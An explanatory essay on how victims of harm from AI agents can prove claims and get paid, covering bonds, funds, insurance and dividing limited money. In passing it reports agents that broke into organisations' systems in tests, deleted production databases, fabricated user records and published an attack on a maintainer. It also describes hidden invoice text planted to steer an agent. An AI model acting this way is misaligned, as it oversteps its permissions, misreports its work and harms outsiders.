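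Regulators have also accepted unsecured promises to pay for clean-up from coal companies that looked financially strong. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, it had backed $411 million of clean-up work in Wyoming with such promises. The state at first settled for a priority claim of $61 million. A similar exemption for large AI developers would be unwise, because a company's promise is worth least when the company is failing.

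A regulator cannot measure an agent's future harm the way it can survey a mine. It could initially base the bond on the number of agents a developer runs and the systems they can reach, and recalculate it as these grow. It should also keep the bond for some time after the developer retires a model, since victims may discover their losses late.

### Repair in kind

Victims sometimes need information before money. Anthropic models got into three organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models used common weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Anthropic found no lasting harm. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Telling them was a useful repair because they could then fix the weaknesses before a criminal found them.

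A developer could also pay to secure the victim's systems. The victim should choose the security firm, because the victim may not want to give the company whose agents broke in further access to those systems.

The logs would show which files the agents opened and which passwords the victim needs to change. Releasing the logs would cost the developer little, but they may contain other people's data, trade secrets and evidence for a lawsuit. An independent investigator could read the full logs and give each victim the parts about its own systems.

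Hugging Face asked OpenAI for computing power, which some victims could use but the flour mill could not. Providing computing power can also make a repair look more expensive than it is. If computing power with a list price of $100 million cost the developer $40 million to supply, the developer would bear only $40 million of a $100 million loss. Victims should be able to ask for cash instead.

### Orders to repair

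Voluntary repair depends on goodwill, but courts and regulators can also order repairs. In the United States, for example, car makers must tell owners about safety defects and fix them free of charge. Under the US law on toxic waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a polluter to clean up. If the polluter refuses without good reason, the agency can do the work, recover the cost and seek a penalty of up to three times that cost.

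The Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's AI task force, has a much weaker legal basis for its broader demand of 9 October that developers remedy all harm from incidents involving their models. Eastland quotes the task force as adding that "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the administration acted after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. A week after the demand, the task force was working to a 120-day timetable, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

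Read literally, the demand would entitle the flour mill to its whole $40,000, even though most American courts would give it nothing in a negligence case. But the mill cannot sue based on a task force's statement, and the demand sets no amounts and names nobody to judge whether a remedy is adequate. Developers may still comply, since they want good relations with the government and President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. A law like the one on toxic waste would be more dependable. It could let an agency order repairs, pay for them if the developer refused, and then bill the developer.

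### Does paying directly make developers careful?

Direct payment gives a developer a strong incentive to prevent harm, as long as the developer pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose the password check would prevent $8 million of harm, spread across 200 businesses that would each lose $40,000. If the developer had to compensate all of them, it would spend $3 million on the check.

But the developer often knows about the harm before the victims do. If only a third of the 200 businesses found out, as in Anthropic's three cases, the check would save the developer about $2.7 million and would no longer be worth its cost. Three cases are far too few to show how often this happens, and Anthropic did tell the victims. A law could require developers to notify everyone affected and to pay triple compensation for any harm they concealed. If a third of the concealed harm were still discovered, the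 developer would again expect to pay $8 million.

Such a law would need to reward developers for looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts, and a developer that had to pay for every incident it found might review fewer. Outside auditors could sample the logs, and the triple payment could apply to harm that a reasonable search would have found.

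A developer might also pay for silence. It could offer the first business $200,000, five times its loss, for promising to tell nobody. The other 199 might then never learn why their orders had disappeared, and the developer could avoid paying them nearly $8 million. California already restricts settlements that hide the facts of sexual harassment lawsuits, but lets the parties keep the amount secret. The same rule would suit settlements over AI agents, along with a duty to report each incident to a regulator.

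The developer should not decide alone who deserves payment. A court or regulator could appoint the person who handles claims and set their pay, which would avoid the doubts about independence that arose when BP paid its own claims administrator.

Many claims at once can exhaust even a carefully planned bond. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a bond worth ten full claims covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. A fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of failures at once. The regulator could size the bond for a mass failure and divide it in proportion to victims' losses, so that those who filed late would not go unpaid. Victims would still need money from a mutual insurer or an industry fund for losses beyond what the developer owns.

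## How would a victim prove a claim and get paid?

Imagine a furniture retailer whose AI bookkeeping agent compares its invoices with those of a timber supplier. The supplier has given the retailer a login to its accounts system for this purpose. On 3 March the agent cannot make the totals agree, so it marks other customers' unpaid invoices as paid. The supplier stops chasing those customers and notices the mistake only on 10 April. By then two of them have gone bankrupt owing it $55,000, and it spends another $25,000 restoring its records.

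The supplier has lost $80,000. It sells to the retailer but has no contract with the agent's developer. It could sue the retailer under their sales contract, but the retailer has no money. The case is fictional, including its dates, sums and the terms of its fund, insurance offer and guarantee, but the laws and studies are real.

### Four things to prove

| Question | Best evidence | Who holds it? |
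|---|---|---|
| Did an agent change the invoices? | The accounts system's log, matched with the agent's own | Supplier and retailer |
| On whose instructions? | The retailer's prompts, permissions and approvals | Retailer |
| Which model and safeguards were running? | Model version, settings and safety filter records | Mostly the developer |
| Would the supplier have lost the money anyway? | Invoices, payment histories and bankruptcy files | Supplier |

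The supplier's log shows that someone used the retailer's login, but not whether it was an agent or an employee. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that investigators of a claim over an AI system must reconstruct the system's state at the time, as well as list the events. They need seven kinds of record: instructions, inputs, model details, tools and logins, human approvals, the resulting actions and the loss itself. An outsider should be able to work out what happened from these records without relying on anyone's memory, but doesn't need to be able to replay it perfectly.

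Leung and colleagues advise companies that use AI to get a contractual right to their vendors' records. The supplier has no such contract, so it would normally need a court order to see the records. The supplier also cannot rely on the agent's explanation. In the Replit case, the agent that deleted a database also created about 4,000 fake user records.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, identifies a further problem, which is that "the record is produced by the suspects". A public fingerprint of each log, like those in Hua and colleagues' guarantee, can reveal later changes, but it can't show that the log was complete to begin with. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested public fingerprints in a simulated dispute between companies. Ordinary logs were enough to settle the facts, but without a public fingerprint, a neutral outsider had to trust one side's key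 or server to check them.

Records of what an agent did often have gaps. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), people routinely copy an agent's output into other systems that drop the technical details, and several vendors may each hold part of the record. *Acting with AI* proposes letting courts count missing logs against whoever controlled the logging, but a court would first have to know who was responsible for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers build the logging tools and deployers configure and protect them. Where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep the records consistent.

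### Can investigators find the cause?

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulates a mistake much like the bookkeeping agent's. An agent has to update one record, but it selects the wrong one at an early step and carries the error through later steps. Five AI models investigated 312 runs, 216 of which contained a planted fault.

With the logs that standard monitoring tools keep, the models almost always noticed that something had gone wrong, but they found the step where the error began at most 0.5% of the time. With full records, the weakest model found that step 33.8% of the time and the best two found it 97.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero for all five models when Zhu and Pu removed the record of what the agent had selected. The supplier should therefore ask first for the entry that shows which customer's account the agent chose and why.

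Real failures are harder to diagnose. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label the cause of each. With full records, their main automated method identified the responsible component 65.9% of the time but the decisive step only 30.3% of the time. Zhu and Pu's five models identified the decisive step in 9.6–24.3% of almost the same set of runs, but their inputs were shortened.

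Rerunning the agent can help show whether a safeguard would have prevented the loss. When Chen and colleagues restarted runs from a suspect step and tested what would have happened otherwise, accuracy on the decisive step rose to 33.3%. The developer would have to keep the old model available for this.

A court does not always need to know exactly which step failed. If the retailer had no money and the developer's model had clearly chosen the wrong account, the supplier might need to prove only the model's mistake. When one component makes a mistake that another should have caught, Chen and colleagues label the second as at fault. Courts need not adopt that rule and could hold both the developer and the retailer responsible.

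An AI investigator may also sound more certain about a cause than the evidence allows. Zhu and Pu created pairs of runs with different causes but identical visible records. On the more detailed pairs, two models named a single cause every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases, and in none when prompted to rule out other explanations first. Anyone who uses AI to assess claims should test it on cases where the evidence can't prove the cause.

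*Acting with AI* proposes using the log to answer four questions. Did a person set the goal? Do the agent's steps connect that goal to the harm? Did the agent stay within its permissions? Did it do something risky, such as affecting an outsider, without asking for confirmation? Here the retailer asked the agent to reconcile invoices, and to do this the agent altered other customers' accounts without asking. That suggests the responsibility lies with whoever let it make such changes without confirmation, which could be the developer, the retailer or both.

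No one can tell from the agent's log whether the two bankrupt customers would have paid. If they would have paid only 60% of what they owed, the agent caused $33,000 of that loss, and the claim falls to $58,000. Suppose the supplier can show that both were still paying their other bills in full throughout March. The claim then stays at $80,000.

### Four routes to payment

In a US lawsuit, the supplier would have to prove carelessness and get past the usual rule against recovering purely financial losses. To do that, it could argue that the agent damaged the supplier's property by corrupting its records, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If the supplier won in full, it would keep $38,333 after paying a third of the award to its lawyer and $15,000 for an expert report.

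In Europe, companies such as the supplier cannot claim under the new product liability directive, but it would help a private individual. A court can order disclosure of evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand is also liable.

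A new European law could cover companies too. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the case for such a law after the Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive. But lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Under a no-fault fund, the supplier sends in its change log and invoices, and the retailer confirms that its agent was using the login. The fund pays up to $60,000 per claim.

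**Compulsory insurance.** The supplier needs the same proof as in court, and the developer's policy must cover the loss. The insurer estimates a one-in-four chance of losing in court and offers $20,000. Leung and colleagues score cases from 0 to 3 on each of three points: whether technical limits constrained the agent, whether the evidence survives and whether insurance covers the loss. They apply the scores to PocketOS, a software company whose coding agent reportedly deleted its live database and backups in nine seconds. The case scored 0 for technical limits, 2 for evidence because investigators could probably reconstruct the deletion, and 1 for insurance because cover was uncertain. Nobody has yet tested the scores on a large set of real claims.

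Suppose the developer had offered the guarantee that Hua and colleagues propose and had registered the supplier as a claimant. The supplier would have missed the deadline, because users must file within 30 days of the session's final record and it noticed the damage after 38 days. If it had filed on time, it would have received a fixed $5,000.

Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' proposed bond, how a claim is handled would depend on who signed the evidence. A record signed by the company that runs the supplier's accounts software could lead to payment unless someone challenged it. One signed only by the agent operator's software would go to arbitration.

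| Route | What must the supplier show? | Who holds the key evidence? | Who decides? | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, if it wins | Carelessness, cause and a loss the law recognises | Developer and retailer | A court | $38,333 after costs | $41,667 |
| No-fault fund | A listed loss that an agent caused | Supplier and retailer | An official, then an appeal body | $60,000 | $20,000 |
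| Insurance, by settlement | A plausible lawsuit and a policy that covers it | Developer and retailer | The insurer, or a court if the supplier refuses | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Developer's guarantee | A broken rule, reported on time | Developer | An independent verifier | Nothing | $80,000 |

### Using the same records to set premiums

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing each job an agent does from its activity record, the customer and the task:

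Expected claim = p × v × (1 − r) × insured loss

Here p is the chance of a claim, v is how firmly the records tie the loss to the agent, and r is the share of the insured loss the customer bears. The insured loss is the part above the deductible, up to the policy's limit. Suppose a job has a one-in-1,000 chance of an $80,000 loss, v is 0.8, r is 10%, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $50,000. The expected claim is then $36 per job.

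If poor records cut v to 0.4, it falls to $18 because victims can prove less. An insurer that based premiums only on provable claims would therefore reward bad record-keeping. It could avoid this by making good logs a condition of cover.

In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 jobs, pricing by product alone gave an average error of $17,700, and this method cut it to $569. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged. But Xu and colleagues generated the losses with their own rules, so the result mainly shows that prices can follow those rules. Nobody has checked the rules against insurers' claims.

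The rules were also applied to 1,000 real records from coding agents. Using the records to decide when to stop for review cut the average simulated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% and led to a review in 18.8% of jobs. Only 41 of the records had a financial customer profile, so they provide little evidence about bookkeeping.

### Death, distress, privacy and false accusations

The supplier can value its loss from its accounts, but a bereaved family's grief can't be valued that way. The American fund for victims of the September 11 attacks calculated each family's lost income, then added a fixed $250,000 for the death and $100,000 each for a spouse and any dependants. Total awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, largely because victims' incomes differed. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, later recommended that any future fund pay every family the same amount.

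A fixed sum for grief spares families from arguing over how much they loved someone. Lost income is easier to measure, and a flat payment for it could leave a family with several young children badly short. A fund for AI harms could reasonably pay a fixed sum for grief and also cover proven financial losses. It should raise the fixed sum with inflation, which Congress has never done for vaccine deaths.

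Distress varies more and is easier to exaggerate. A directive from the European Parliament and Council requires "medically recognised" harm to psychological health, which gives officials a diagnosis to check but excludes many people who are frightened or humiliated without becoming ill. The directive also leaves payment for non-material losses to national law, so people with the same illness may receive different amounts in different countries.

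Fixed payments suit most privacy losses, because assessing each one could cost more than the payment. In a 2024 case over data taken from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over personal data. That might be fair for a leaked email address, but too little for the leaked home address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. People with unusual losses should be able to prove them and claim more.

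A false report to the police should first be corrected with everyone who received it. Compensation then depends on what the police did. Under American federal law, a wrongly imprisoned person can receive up to $50,000 for each year of imprisonment, or about $137 a day. At that rate, someone held overnight would receive less than many lawyers charge for an hour, even if they lost their job because of the arrest. A payment schedule could set a higher amount for the first day, with proven losses paid separately.

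Automatic guarantees handle these harms poorly. Hua and colleagues examined an incident in which an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Their program could find in the records that the agent had published the article but could not determine whether it was defamatory.

### Sharing $300 million among 10,000 firms

If the same fault hit 10,000 suppliers in one week and each lost $80,000, their losses would total $800 million, but the available cover is $300 million.

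If each firm had an independent 1% chance of this loss every year, about 100 would claim in a typical year, for a total of $8 million, and $300 million of cover would be ample. If instead one shared fault had a 1% chance each year of hitting all of them, losses would still average $8 million a year, but they would come as a single $800 million loss about once a century. Xu and colleagues show that adding customers does not remove this kind of risk, even if each customer's price is accurate.

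Paying in order of filing would give 3,750 firms their full $80,000 and the other 6,250 nothing. Insurance with a total limit can work much the same way, because insurers often pay claims as they settle them. This rule gets money out quickly, but it is hard to defend for a mass accident because it favors firms with lawyers on call and those that happened to notice the damage early.

Dividing the money equally gives each firm $30,000, and so does paying every firm the same percentage of its loss. The two rules produce different payments when some firms lose more than others. Suppose instead that 9,000 firms lost $20,000 each and 1,000 lost $620,000 each, which again totals $800 million.

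| Rule | Firm that lost $20,000 | Firm that lost $620,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | All or nothing | All or nothing |
| Equal payments, up to each firm's loss | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Same percentage for everyone | $7,500 | $232,500 |

Equal payments fully compensate most victims and avoid long arguments over small claims. But they leave the worst-hit firms with less than a fifth of what they lost, and a large firm could try to claim through several subsidiaries to collect more than one payment. Paying every victim the same percentage of their loss, the usual rule among unsecured creditors in a bankruptcy, treats each dollar of loss alike.

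Injuries are a good reason to depart from paying everyone the same percentage. In the example of 10,000 firms with equal losses, suppose the fault also injures 100 people, who lose $1 million each. Equal percentages would give each injured person $333,333 and each firm $26,667. Paying the injured first would give them the full $1 million each and leave each firm $20,000. Each firm would get $6,667 less, and the extra money could pay for an injured person's lifetime of care. A 1997 nuclear liability treaty gives claims for death and injury this priority. If injury claims alone could use up the money, a legislature might reserve a small share for firms facing closure.

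Whoever divides the money also has to start paying before knowing the total value of the claims. After the tanker Erika sank off France in 1999, the international oil fund first paid half of each accepted claim and later raised this to the full amount. A fund for AI harms could pay each supplier $15,000 immediately and the rest after the deadline for claims.

### Claims from other countries

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 firms are outside the United States. European courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so a French supplier might have a good claim for its lost income while a German supplier had none. Liability insurance would then pay only the French supplier, but a fund could apply the same rule to both.

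A victim who wins in court at home may still have trouble collecting from a foreign developer. The United States has not ratified the 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign judgments, so a French firm that won damages in France against an American developer would have to ask an American state court to enforce the judgment. Victims would be much better off if they could sue a local insurer directly.

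EU law also helps individuals who cannot identify a responsible company in the EU. They can ask the distributor to name one or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it does not answer within a month. They have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A global fund would need a similarly generous deadline, since foreign victims may hear about the fault late.

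### False claims

When there isn't enough money to pay every claim in full, each false claim reduces what honest victims receive. If 500 invented firms joined the 10,000 real ones and each claimed $80,000, every payment would fall from $30,000 to $28,571, and the fraudsters would take $14.3 million. Checking all 10,500 claims at $500 each would cost $5.25 million, which would be worth spending if it caught most of the false claims. With only 100 false claims, the fraudsters would take about $3 million, less than the cost of checking every claim, so checking a sample would make more sense.

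The developer's logs could make claims easier to verify by listing every account its agents changed. A fund could contact the firms that hold those accounts and look more closely at claims from anyone not listed. It should not reject those claims automatically, because the logs may be incomplete and the developer may benefit from the gaps.

Some claimants might cause the harm themselves. A dishonest supplier could hide text in an invoice telling the agent to alter its records, and then file a claim. The supplier would be paid under Hua and colleagues' guarantee, because they think an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to trick it. That is a sensible test of the agent, but a fixed payout would let the supplier profit without having suffered a loss. A fund that paid only proven losses would be harder to exploit, and a full log would contain the hidden text.

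Deposits also deter false claims. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, both the claimant and anyone who challenges the claim put money at risk. If the two deposits are equal and checking costs little, a challenge is worthwhile only when the claim is more likely false than true. But a supplier that has just lost $80,000 may struggle to raise a deposit. A fund could instead charge nothing upfront and recover its costs from anyone it proves has lied.
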